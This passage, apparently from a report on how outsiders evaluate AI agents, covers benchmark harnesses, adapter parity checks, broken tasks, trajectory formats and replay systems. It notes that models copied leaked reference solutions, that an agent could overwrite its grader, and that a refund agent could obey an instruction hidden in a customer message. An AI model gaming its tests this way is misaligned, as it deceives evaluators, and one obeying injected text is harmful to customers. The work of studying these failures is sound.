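Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a dataset of inputs, a solver, which can be an agent, and a scorer. If someone else wrote the agent, the tester can connect it through a bridge that handles its model calls. The agent runs in a sandbox and sends its requests to an address that accepts a commercial model provider's format. Inspect forwards them to the model the tester has chosen and logs the exchange. The shop could therefore hand over its scaffold nearly unchanged, although the tester would still need an order database and a payment service for the tools to call. In a 2025 comparison with their own product, Kapoor and colleagues credited Inspect with covering many domains but rated its support for parallel runs and log analysis as limited.

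METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a task format, the Task Standard, in 2024. Each family of tasks was a Python class, with methods that listed the tasks, prepared the machine, gave the agent its instructions and scored its submission. METR ran the tasks on its own platform, Vivaria, and later moved to Inspect, using a bridge for tasks in the old format. Early adopters of the Task Standard had to translate their tasks again or depend on that bridge.

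AgentBeats, from the University of California, Berkeley, turns the benchmark into an agent that assesses other agents. The assessor sends tasks to the tested agent over A2A, can offer it tools over MCP, and scores the outcome. In a refund test, the assessor would play the customer, serve invented orders through its own version of `look_up_order`, and check that the refund came to $38. The two agents can run on different machines with different owners, which suits an outside tester. But the refund agent would have to accept the assessor's tools in place of its own. A shop has good reason to forbid that in a deployed agent, because a stranger could use the same access to change what the agent can do.

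### What the count leaves out

The comparison of 1,760 with 102 does not account for differences in the work each adapter required. Terminal-Bench, CompileBench and SkillsBench needed no adapter because they were written in Harbor's format. SpreadsheetBench relied on Windows-only software, which its adapter had to replace with LibreOffice. The adapter also had to correct 11 faults in the scoring code. For CyberGym, a set of 1,507 security tasks, the files needed to check every solution take up roughly 10 terabytes, so the team checked only ten solutions.

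If every agent must run on every benchmark, the shared format replaces 1,760 direct connections with 102 adapters, about a 17th as many, so it would still save money if an adapter cost 16 times as much as a direct connection. The saving is smaller when fewer agents are tested. The large comparison by Shi and colleagues used four scaffolds on 54 benchmarks, which means 216 direct connections or 58 adapters. At that scale, an adapter that costs four times as much as a direct connection wipes out the saving, unless later users share the cost.

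A shared format also leaves some pairwise checking in place, because the number of pairs that could be incompatible still grows as *m* × *n*, even if the code grows only as *m* + *n*. Before each full evaluation, the team ran about 1% of the tasks with every combination of model and scaffold, partly because some scaffolds would not install in some benchmarks' containers.

Harnesses also need upkeep. Harbor's format keeps changing, so a team regularly goes through the existing adapters to keep them compatible. Kapoor and colleagues had similar trouble with agents. Many scaffolds broke when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without support for an option those scaffolds relied on. A bug in the logging library took months to fix, even though Kapoor and colleagues had direct access to the library's engineers. Each of these repairs is small, but a harness with 80 benchmarks and 22 agents may need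 many of them.

Coding agents have made adapters easier to write, and Harbor publishes a version of its full specification for AI agents, with commands and pass criteria for each step. Checking adapters still takes considerable human work. Each one goes through an automated review, then one to three trained reviewers, then the team's lead, and these reviews have produced more than 10,000 comments on GitHub. For premise 3, this means that writing 1,760 connections no longer sounds impossible if each takes little work, but the total work still grows with the number of connections if each one needs a check. A sample record in Harbor's guide lists a cost of $150 for checking one adapter. At that price, 80 checks would cost $12,000 and 1,760 would cost $264,000.

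### Parity experiments

The most expensive check is the parity experiment, in which the adapter's author runs the same agent, with the same model, prompts and settings, on the original and adapted benchmarks, normally three times each. This comparison is needed because an adapter can run without errors and still change the test. For example, a reworded instruction or a different default setting can move scores by several points.

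This brings back some of the work that the shared format was supposed to remove. If the original benchmark supports none of Harbor's agents, the author has to copy its code and connect one of them by hand, or rebuild the benchmark's own agent inside Harbor. With at least one such pairing for each of 80 benchmarks, the total rises from 102 adapters to as many as 182 pieces of work, still far below 1,760.

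Harbor counts the original and adapted versions of a benchmark as matching if their score ranges overlap. Suppose the original refund benchmark gives 61%, 64% and 67%, and the adapted one gives 55%, 58% and 61%. The highest adapted score equals the lowest original score, so the adapter passes, even though the averages are six points apart.

The rule becomes easier to pass as the number of runs grows. If an adapter is perfect, all six scores come from the same distribution. There are 20 equally likely ways to divide six ranked scores into two groups of three, and in two of them every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. Ignoring ties, a perfect adapter therefore fails one time in ten with three runs on each side, and less than one time in a hundred with five. But extra runs also widen both ranges, so an adapter with a small real fault becomes more likely to pass, even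 though more data should make the fault easier to find.

Shi and colleagues instead say that the two averages should agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if someone repeated the whole set of runs. In the example, the six-point gap is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, which is enough to make a careful tester suspicious. A useful next step, from Harbor's guide, is to list the tasks that the agent solved on only one side. If the two sides have about the same number of these tasks, chance is the likely cause. If nearly all of them are on the original side, the adapter probably broke something.

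The individual experiments vary a lot in how much they can establish.

| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Result or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| DA-Code (data science) | All 479 adapted tasks | A permutation test found no significant difference |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | All 80 | Accuracy agreed under a t-test |
| FeatureBench (adding software features) | 30 of 200 | Some disagreements remained, which the team puts down to chance |
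| CyberGym (security) | 10 of 1,507 | Each task is worth ten percentage points |
| QuixBugs (bug repair) | All 80 | The comparison goes through an older Terminal-Bench adapter, with a different agent for each half |
| AIME (mathematics) | All 60 | The original has no agent, so there was nothing to compare |

DA-Code and SciCode offer good evidence that an adapter can preserve a benchmark. Ten tasks from CyberGym could reveal a large fault but not a shift of a few points. When a new adapter is compared with an older one instead of the original benchmark, as with QuixBugs, two small discrepancies in the same direction could add up to one that would have failed a direct test.

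It is harder to say how often adaptation fails. Harbor does not accept an adapter without demonstrated parity, and the paper's catalogue covers only adapters with a completed experiment, so benchmarks that never matched would mostly be missing. Harbor accepts some differences with an explanation, for instance where a benchmark depends on an outside service that gives varying answers. Its records also have a field for agents whose scores did not match, so an adapter can be sound for one agent and doubtful for another.

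The choice of model also affects whether a parity experiment can detect a faulty adapter. For CRUST-Bench, in which agents translate programs from C to Rust, the experiment used GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the large comparison. A weak model will fail most of the hard tasks with or without the adapter, so the two scores will agree even if the adapter has made those tasks impossible.

### GAIA2 and the broken tasks

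GAIA2 is a benchmark of 800 scenarios in simulated apps, where events occur while the agent works. In some scenarios, the agent's actions trigger an event that it must then handle. In the first check of Harbor's adapter, the reference solutions succeeded in all 800 scenarios. For the parity experiment, the team used 100 scenarios and the benchmark's default agent.

In all four GAIA2 tasks that later reached human reviewers, the adapter never fired the event the verifier was waiting for. One run with Claude Code lasted 270 steps and 36 hours, and the agent got an empty list every time it checked for notifications. Every model failed these four tasks in every scaffold.

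The checks probably used a different mode of the adapter from the real runs. The adapter has a native mode for the benchmark's own agent and reference solutions, and a second mode that gives other agents the tools over MCP, through a helper program running alongside the task. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, which announces a test set drawn from the adapted benchmarks, traces the fault to that helper program, so the checks probably never ran the part that failed. The parity experiment had shown that the adapter worked for one agent, but the adapter was meant to support others. GAIA2 also supplied 100 of the 6,627 tasks in the large comparison, where any task with this fault would have counted as a failure by the agent.

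The reviewers found the fault because they were looking for tasks that were hard for the right reasons. They began with the 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models had solved in at most six of 18 attempts. An AI auditor then read each task with its tests and trajectories and cut the list to 307. Fourteen people reviewed those and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. After further repairs and exclusions, 82 tasks remained.

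The one-third figure does not extend to all benchmark tasks, because these tasks were selected for difficulty, and a broken task that nobody can solve always looks hard. The true share of broken tasks among hard ones may be higher than a third, because the AI auditor had already rejected three quarters of the hard tasks, many presumably for the same faults.

Some of the faults came from the adapters. The adapter for MMAU, a test of audio understanding, replaced the audio with a transcript but still graded agents on questions such as who was speaking or in what mood. Other faults were already in the benchmarks. In one task from Humanity's Last Exam, the reference answer was wrong, and the judge rejected the right answer in all 18 attempts. A long-document benchmark accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points". One task in FeatureBench required a module name that its instruction never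 gave, and 14 runs by different agents failed in exactly the same way.

Broken tasks can also inflate agents' scores. Terminal-Bench reports that some FeatureBench containers included a clean copy of the reference solution, which stronger models copied wholesale. If the verifier runs in the same container as the agent, the agent can overwrite the software that grades it. Harbor's first check cannot catch these problems because the reference solution passes in all of these cases, but reading trajectories can reveal them. Kapoor and colleagues discovered through their logs that a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the test. They had to discard all their runs with that scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

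These cases show that an outside tester may learn little about an agent from a low score, even on a well-connected benchmark. A common format makes faulty tasks easier to find, because reviewers can compare many agents on the same task and notice when they all fail identically. But the format does not make the tasks sound, and someone still has to pay reviewers to check them.

### Doing without a standard

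One objection to standards is that benchmark authors and agent developers don't need to adopt them if software can translate between benchmarks and agents. Exgentic, a framework from IBM Research, takes this approach. It describes each benchmark's tasks, background information and possible actions in a neutral form, then presents them to each agent in whatever form the agent already uses, such as tool calls or an MCP server. An ICLR Blogposts article proposed this kind of layer above the protocols.

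But the neutral form is itself a shared format, and it needs one translation for each benchmark and one for each agent, so the total is still *m* + *n*. The difference is that the translator's maintainers can write all of them without waiting for anyone's consent. This helps outsiders, and it counts against the claim that agents must share an interface before outsiders can test them. A translator can still alter an agent's behavior by presenting familiar actions in an unfamiliar form, so it needs parity experiments as much as any other adapter.

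Another way to limit the number of connections is to reduce *m*, the number of benchmarks. If everyone agreed on a dozen benchmarks, 22 agents would need 264 connections, which is tedious but feasible. The large comparison gives this idea some support. Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen. After they had picked 12 of the 54, every remaining benchmark's ranking of models and scaffolds had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking from one already chosen. Within a benchmark, three well-chosen tasks reproduced the full ranking with an average correlation of about 0.92.

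These figures somewhat overstate how well small sets work, because the researchers chose the benchmarks and tasks after seeing all the scores. The figures also concern how models rank, and the shop can't tell from a model's general ranking whether its agent will refund $4,471 for a teapot. Specialized benchmarks, including one on financial analysis and one on reading biological figures, were among the hardest to predict from the rest, and outside testers often care about such specialties. Developers can also train for a fixed set, and agents may find its answers online.

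The last alternative is to stop designing standards and let one platform become dominant. METR's move to Inspect and Harbor's growing number of adapters are signs that this is already happening. A dominant platform would give testers most of what a standard promises, and sooner than CUBE would, since CUBE is being adopted slowly. Users would also have one obvious place to report a broken task.

The drawback is that a mistake in the platform affects every agent. All the agents in Harbor's large comparison ran GAIA2 through the same adapter, so a fault in the adapter made the affected tasks impossible for all of them. If several teams had connected their agents separately, one of the connections might well have worked, and the differing results would have pointed to the fault. On the other hand, Terminal-Bench only had to repair the helper program once to fix it for every agent, whereas separate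 teams would have had to find and fix their own errors.

A tester who relies on one platform also depends on the people who run it. Harbor's team decides which adapters to accept and publishes the datasets. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported the large comparison that ranked their own models. Harbor is open source, so a tester who objects to a decision can copy the code and keep using an older version, but then has to maintain the adapters alone.

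## Recording and replaying an agent's run

Connecting an agent to a new environment takes work, so a tester may prefer to start from a run the agent has already made. Suppose the shop hands over the trajectory of a run in which its agent refunded $4,471 for the $38 teapot. The tester can read it without connecting anything. If the tester also has access to the agent, they may be able to rerun all or part of it, using the recorded responses in place of the shop's services. How much they can rerun depends on what the recording contains and how closely the agent repeats its earlier actions.

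### What a trajectory contains

The Harbor team developed the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), a common JSON format for recorded runs. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* lists six agents whose runs Harbor saves in this format, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The step in which the refund agent overpays might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_id": 3,
  "timestamp": "2026-10-02T10:30:05Z",
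  "source": "agent",
  "message": "I'll refund the order now.",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"tool_call_id": "call_2",
     "function_name": "issue_refund",
     "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 4471}}
  ],
  "observation": {
    "results": [
      {"source_call_id": "call_2", "content": "Refund accepted"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The team behind the programming language Go (2026) publishes type definitions for reading ATIF files, with these fields:

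| Level | Fields | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Run | `schema_version`, `session_id`, `trajectory_id` | The ATIF version and the run's identifiers |
| Run | `agent` | The agent's name and version, its model and its three tool definitions |
| Run | `steps` | Everything from the complaint to the closing reply |
| Run | `notes`, `final_metrics` | Comments, total tokens and total cost |
| Run | `continued_trajectory_ref`, `subagent_trajectories` | A link to a later file, and the runs of any helper agents |
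| Step | `step_id`, `timestamp`, `source` | The step's position, its time, and whether it came from the system, the user or the agent |
| Step | `message`, `reasoning_content` | The text, and the model's reasoning if available |
| Step | `model_name`, `reasoning_effort` | The model behind this step and how much reasoning the scaffold asked for |
| Step | `tool_calls`, `observation` | The refund request and its result, linked by an ID |
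| Step | `metrics` | Tokens and cost, and optionally the exact tokens and their probabilities |
| Step | `llm_call_count`, `is_copied_context` | The number of model calls in the step, and whether it is a copy from an earlier run |
| Most levels | `extra` | Anything else the developer wants to keep |

Many of these fields are optional, including the model's name, the timestamps and the tool definitions. ATIF also has no dedicated field for the random seed, the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) or the contents of the order database before the run. Developers can put these in `extra`, but each may do it differently or not at all. An exporter from NVIDIA (2026) copies only the messages from each model request into the user's step, and the rest is labeled in a code comment as "LLM configuration noise". The same code defines an optional place in `extra` for the whole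 request. Two valid ATIF files of the same run can therefore differ in whether they include the temperature, which people rarely need unless they are repeating the run.

A trajectory may also record the tool call in the model's response rather than what the scaffold actually did. The exporter in NVIDIA's *Module atif*, which follows ATIF version 1.7, takes tool calls from the model's response and skips the event that marks the start of the tool. If the shop's scaffold had cut the refund to $100 before calling the payment service, the trajectory would still show a call for $4,471. Harbor's validator would accept this file because it checks only the form, such as whether the steps are in sequence and whether each result refers to a call.

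OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has nearly the opposite strengths. It records each operation as a span, a timed entry with attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for the temperature, the seed, the requested model and the model that answered. But by default it leaves out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results, because they are often large and may be sensitive. A default recording of the refund run would show that `issue_refund` ran and how long it took, but not the order or the amount. Developers can choose to record this content, or store it elsewhere under tighter access controls. The conventions are still in development, and according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attributes have moved to their own repository.

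Neither format captures the state of the environment or runs anything. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF) Core Specification* describes ATOF, which records the raw events from which software can build an ATIF file, as "Not a replay executor". ATOF's first version also lacks a standard field for whether an operation succeeded, failed or was cancelled, so a reader has to work that out from the data. With Birch, the payment service that can time out after accepting a refund, a reader could mistake a timeout for a failed refund.

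### From reading a record to rerunning the agent

People use "replay" for several activities, which answer different questions.

| Activity | Model calls | Tool calls | Question in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | None | None | What did the agent refund? |
| Full replay | All recorded | All recorded | Does the scaffold's own code still handle these responses correctly? |
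| Partial replay | Some recorded, some live | Some recorded, some live | Would the new `issue_refund` block this request? |
| Rerun | All live | All live, in the shop or a sandbox | Would the agent overpay again? |

NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) is an open-source recorder with five replay modes, each with its own rules for what runs again and what the system refuses to do. A tester who reports that an agent "passed replay" should therefore specify which mode they used.

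Partial replay can go back to a chosen point in a run and continue from there. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that replays the recorded model responses and tool results up to a checkpoint, restores the agent's files from a saved version, and then runs the rest live. Like a sandbox snapshot, the system cannot undo a refund at an outside payment provider, because it restores only the files it tracks.

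Harbor can also start one agent from another's trajectory. According to Harbor's *Loading trajectories*, the conversion from ATIF may lose system messages, images and details specific to the first agent. Loading an agent's native log avoids this loss but works only with the same agent. Neither method restores the sandbox's files. An agent could therefore start with a conversation in which it has already refunded order 4471, but with a fresh database that has no record of the refund.

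Some systems replay an agent's run for purposes other than testing its choices. *AgentReplay* (2026) compares the speed of model servers by feeding them recorded tokens and tool delays. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records a routine task once and then repeats its tool calls without the model, filling in new dates and results. This suits a task like a scheduled weather report, but the method cannot yet handle tasks that branch, and it repeats any poor choice made in the first run.

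### Chronicle's six incidents

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to turn a bad run into a test that a developer can repeat after every code change. The developer marks each boundary with a line of code. Each time the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves a record, called an envelope, of the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels envelopes by name and position, so the refund agent's four model calls become `agent[1]` to `agent[4]`. When the agent crosses a boundary for the third time in a replay, Chronicle supplies the third envelope saved for that boundary.

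The benchmark consists of six small agents that each call a model, then a tool, then the model again. In the first incident, an agent issues a refund equal to the order number. In the others, an agent sends an invoice in the wrong currency, sells about $190,000 of shares when asked to sell about $1,000, emails too many people, pays into a substituted account, or deletes a production file. Each incident has an unguarded tool that carries out the action and a guarded tool that blocks it.

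In the cut-point tests, the first model call comes from the recording, while the tool and the second model call run live. Each test checks that the new tool refuses the recorded request. In all six incidents, the unguarded tool failed the test, while the guarded tool and a harmless edit passed. Because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and checks together, these results mainly show that the mechanism works.

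They then made 192 versions of the guarded tools, each with one small change, such as a different constant or comparison operator. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them. When every boundary returned its recorded output, the tests detected none.

The baseline's zero follows from its design, because a change to a tool's code cannot affect a test that never runs the tool. It also rejected all six correct fixes. A tougher comparison would have been an ordinary software test that calls the refund tool directly with an amount of 4,471, which might catch many of the same changes. Chronicle's advantage over such a test is that the input comes from a real run and the developer can see what the agent does after the refusal.

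The checks detected 51 of the 192 altered versions, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. Of the 141 that passed, 110 behaved no differently on the recorded input. For example, if the guard blocks refunds above $100 and the altered version blocks refunds of $100 or more, both block a refund of $4,471, and only a recording with a refund of exactly $100 could tell them apart. The other 31 still blocked the action but changed details that the checks ignored, such as a status label. Because a recording tests only one input, a developer who wants to know whether the cap works at its edge needs more recordings or has to write some inputs by hand.

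The main limitation is that the model calls were simulated. Each "model" was ordinary code that always gave the same answer, so it is unsurprising that 20 full replays were identical. A real model whose refund is blocked might apologize, try a smaller amount or look up the order again. The benchmark doesn't show how often this would happen or whether the tests would still work. Chawla and Koul used one real model, Qwen3.5 4B, but only to measure delay. Recording took about 23 microseconds per crossing, while a model call took about three seconds.

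Chronicle also has gaps that matter outside the benchmark. It raises an error if the agent crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect when the same calls happen in a different order. Because it matches calls by name and position, an agent that looked up order 4417 during the replay would receive the answer for order 4471 if that was the order in the recording. It cannot yet reproduce an exception at a recorded boundary, so it cannot replay some time-outs, and it does not capture parallel tool calls. If a developer forgets to mark a call that reads the clock or a database, that call runs live during the replay.

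Developers can work around most of this because they know their own code. An outside tester would need the shop to mark the boundaries and share the code, so Chronicle helps with premise 2 only after the shop agrees to cooperate.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the token, or word fragment, with the highest score, so the same request should produce the same text. Hosted models often produce different text anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes the variation to rounding and to the way providers group requests.

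The model computes each token's score by adding many numbers, and the computer rounds the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the score. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference may change which one the model chooses. The model continues from that token, so its later text and tool calls may also change.

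A fixed seed does not remove this problem, and some frontier models do not accept a temperature setting. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly, but a tester can do this only if the model's weights are available. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes methods that reduce the variation on the server, but the provider would have to adopt them. The paper also cites studies in which repeated agent runs diverged early but sometimes still reached the same result.

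In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) proposes a protocol for measuring such differences. The tester states what stays fixed, keeps a separate record of every attempt, chooses what to compare and inspects the cases that changed. The comparison can cover the final decision, the set of tools used, or their order, arguments or results. The protocol distinguishes a live rerun, in which the tools may return new data, from a controlled replay, which uses a frozen environment or a fixed rule for tool responses. If the refund agent behaves differently in a live rerun, the cause could be the agent or a change in the order database.

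Khatchadourian applied this to 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance and data-quality cases. On the data-quality task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. The refund agent could likewise pay the correct $38 in all three runs but verify the customer's identity in only one.

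The number of runs affects these percentages. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*. This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, so two equally consistent agents could look very different if a tester runs one three times and the other eight times.

Newer models show the same pattern. In July, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases and measured the share of runs that matched the most common result for the case.

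| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the figures in the last row are closer to total disagreement than they appear. Some differences were harmless, such as a reworded explanation in a request to a human, but others changed the evidence the agent found. In one case, Sonnet searched for earlier fixes and found nothing in one run, but in the other two it used a slightly different phrase and found a record of 50 similar cases. In contrast, two small local models repeated a workflow of four required tool calls exactly in every case with complete records, though that workflow left them few choices.

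Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, measures how often replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of assuming that they will. It uses the variation between replays to find the step that caused a failure. The system keeps the recorded steps before a chosen point, has the model decide again there, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. Suppose the refund agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a customer's message. Some runs may end well if the agent decides again before requesting the refund, but not if it only rewrites the closing reply, because the money has already been sent.

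When an agent decides again at an early step, everything after that step can change too, so an irrelevant first step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference.

Failures with two causes need another method. In one artificial test, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the system redraws it. Redrawing both cuts the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 percentage points. Testing the steps one at a time counts part of this effect twice. Shah instead uses each step's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over the possible orders of redrawing the steps. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 for each step. The validation used only artificial cases like this one, and Shah gives no match rates for hosted models, so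 it is unclear how well the method would work on a deployed agent.

### Calls that leave the recording

A recording contains no response to a call that the agent did not make in the recorded run, and even an unchanged agent may make such a call. If each call independently matches the recording with probability *p*, all *n* calls in a run match it with probability *p*^*n*.

| Chance that each call matches | 20-call run stays on the recording | 100-call run stays on the recording |
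|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Assuming that each call matches independently is a strong assumption. Suppose half the tasks leave the agent no choice, so every call matches, and in the other half each call matches 90% of the time. The average match rate is still 95%, but now 56% of 20-call runs and about 50% of 100-call runs match the recording throughout. The recording would cover every run of the tasks that leave no choice, but almost no long runs of the others. Misses also tend to cluster, because an agent that has received new information is likely to make different follow-up calls.

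The simplest rule is to stop the replay at the first unmatched call. NovaFabric's mocked replay, which uses recorded responses in place of live ones, ends with an error as soon as anything diverges. This avoids invented data and shows the tester that the agent has changed, but not whether the new behavior is better or worse. Scoring only the runs that finish biases the result toward cases where the new agent behaved like the old one. If a revised refund agent started looking up the wrong orders, for example, the runs containing that error could all be excluded from the score.

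Matching requests to recorded calls more loosely lets more runs continue. It is safe to ignore the order of fields in a JSON request, and perhaps differences in capitalization. But returning the closest recorded call would be a mistake. If an agent wrongly asks for order 4417, the closest match is probably the correct order, 4471, so the agent would get the right customer's details and the test would hide the error. Archived web pages present a similar problem when an agent follows a link to a page that nobody saved.

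A third approach is to have a language model make up the missing response. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, stores responses from real travel services. When a call has no exact match, the system gives the eight most similar stored calls to a model, which writes a plausible answer in the same format. The system logs these answers separately so that researchers can later replace them with real ones. A plausible list of hotels may be good enough for planning a trip. But for order 4417, the model would have to invent a customer and a purchase, and those invented details would determine whether a $38 refund is correct. A simulator that runs on a hosted model would also bring back the variation that recording was supposed to remove.

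Finally, the tester can switch to live services, which have to be in the state that the recorded responses imply. If the live payment service has no record of a refund made in the recorded part, the agent may refund the customer again, as with Birch's overnight delay, but here the test would cause the error. To avoid this, the tester needs a working order database and payment service that can be put into any state the recording reaches. Building these means building most of a sandbox, and the recording then only saves the tester from running the first few steps.

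Replay works best when the agent's choices are fixed and only the surrounding code changes. It is a poor substitute for a controllable environment when a developer wants to know how a new model or prompt will behave. This limitation supports premise 1, but it doesn't show that the environment needs a common interface, because a developer can record and replay runs just as well through private interfaces.

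### What an outsider can establish from a trajectory

An outsider with only the trajectory can still find faults. In the refund run, the recorded order shows a price of $38 and the agent requests $4,471 in its next call, so the error is visible without rerunning the agent. Reading many runs can reveal how often this happens, and a common format makes it easier to use the same software for different agents. For example, Transluce offers a converter that loads ATIF files into its analysis tool, Docent. The converter rejects files with images, continuations or references to subagents, so the file for a complaint with a photo of the cracked lid would not load.

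Establishing that the record is complete is harder. Khatchadourian tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs by two small models. Even with every call deleted, the records of repeated runs matched each other perfectly, and a format check accepted all of them. A check for required tools caught only the 24 runs in which the task needed tools. Comparing each record with a second one, made where the tools ran, caught all 48. For the refund agent, the second record could be the payment provider's log, if the outsider can access it.

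NovaFabric can sign and timestamp a record so that readers can detect later changes. But by default its recorder lets the agent keep running if recording fails, so a signed record can still have gaps. A signature also doesn't show that the shop handed over all its runs rather than only the good ones.

Recorded settings can be wrong too. Khatchadourian's older logs listed a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the requests had never included a temperature. A recorded tool result such as "Refund accepted" shows what the agent received, but not whether Birch moved the money overnight.

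A trajectory also cannot show how the agent would respond to something that did not happen in the run, such as a hidden instruction or a second time-out, so an outsider has to run the agent to find out.

Redaction can remove evidence that the run produced. Chronicle strips secrets and personal data before it saves anything, but is meant to keep the structure its checks use. Suppose the shop replaces every order number with `[ORDER]`. A reader can no longer tell whether the agent refunded the order in the complaint, and a replay that matches on arguments cannot distinguish order 4471 from order 4417. Consistent labels such as `ORDER_1` and `ORDER_2` would fix both problems, but would still hide that the refund amount equaled the order number, which is the best clue to why the agent overpaid.

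Redaction can also hide leaks. If the shop deletes a customer's card number wherever it appears, nobody can see that the agent copied it into an email to someone else. Replacing the number with `CARD_1` would keep the leak visible without revealing the number, provided the redaction software recognizes every form in which the agent might write it. The shop could instead check for leaks before redacting and share only the results, but the outsider would then have to trust the shop's test.

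## Simulated tools, services and users

When an agent makes a call that the recording doesn't cover, the tester needs another way to produce a response. The tester can write fixed replies, build a small working service with its own database, or have a language model make up each reply from the tool's description. The agent sees the same tools in all three cases.

### Three versions of the refund service

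Suppose the agent refunds $38 on order 4471. The customer asks whether the money is on its way, and the agent looks up the order again before answering.

| Stand-in | Reply to the refund | Second lookup of order 4471 | Lookup of order 4417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned replies | "Refund accepted" | Teapot, $38, not refunded | The same teapot |
| Service with a database | "Refund accepted" | Teapot, $38, refunded | Another customer's kettle |
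| Language model | "Refund accepted" | Probably refunded, but perhaps $35 or not at all | An invented customer and purchase |

Canned replies take minutes to write, and they are good enough if the test ends at the first important call, for example when a tester only wants to know whether the agent requests $38 or $4,471. In a longer test, they can cause a careful agent to fail while one that never checks its work passes. An agent that checks the order after the refund sees no refund and may pay again, so the verifier records a double refund that the stand-in caused.

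A working service avoids this problem because both tools use the same record:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = orders[order_id]
    if order["refunded"] + amount > order["price"]:
        return "Error: refund exceeds purchase price"
    order["refunded"] += amount
    return "Refund accepted"
```

This version rejects a second full refund, as Alder does, so it would hide the double payments that Birch can make after a time-out. The code also blocks a refund of $4,471. If the real service has no such limit, the verifier has to count the attempt as a failure even though no money moved. A stateful service keeps its replies consistent with each other, but someone still has to make them match the real service's.

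A language model can simulate tools without separate code for each one, so one model can stand in for hundreds of services. But the state of an order, for example, exists only in the text the model has seen so far, and a later reply may contradict an earlier one. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for such simulators, cites research in which models predicted a program's results less accurately as the number of linked updates grew. A simulated week of orders, payments and deliveries could involve hundreds of updates, compared with only a few for a single refund.

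### Language models in place of tools

ToolEmu was an early system that used language models to emulate tools. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) write in *τ-bench* that it was meant to expose safety risks from agents misusing tools. Emulation suits tests of rare and harmful actions because a tester doesn't have to build a banking system to find out whether an agent would empty an account. But the user in a ToolEmu test gave one complete instruction at the start, so the agent never had to ask for missing details, such as an order number.

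MCP makes this kind of simulation easy to set up because every server already provides descriptions of its tools. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a virtual tool system that gives a language model the server's description, the tool's input schema and the agent's arguments, and prompts it to generate a realistic output. A tester could do the same for Birch in an afternoon, but the simulation would probably miss the double payment unless Birch's documentation mentioned it.

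*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) combines recorded replies with replies generated by a language model. Its predecessor, ToolBench, relied on a large collection of public web services, many of which later stopped working. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues called them again, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. StableToolBench first searches about 165,000 saved replies, then tries the real service, and finally uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate a reply from the documentation and up to five real examples. It saves the result so that repeated calls get the same answer. The saved replies covered about 97% of calls by older agents whose earlier runs had helped build the collection, and between 76% and 91% of calls by newer ones.

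The system stores each saved reply under the tool's name and arguments. If the refund agent looked up order 4471 again after the refund, it would get the answer saved from the first lookup, before the refund. Outdated replies matter less for services that only supply information. For a weather service, for example, Guo and colleagues consider any reasonable temperature acceptable.

Three people compared pairs of real and simulated replies from 70 services to judge which were more realistic. They had trouble telling them apart and chose the simulated reply more often than the real one. In a separate check of 50 simulated replies, one person judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation. Agents also need replies to be correct, but these checks only measure whether replies look right, so a well-formatted record of a refund that never happened would pass both.

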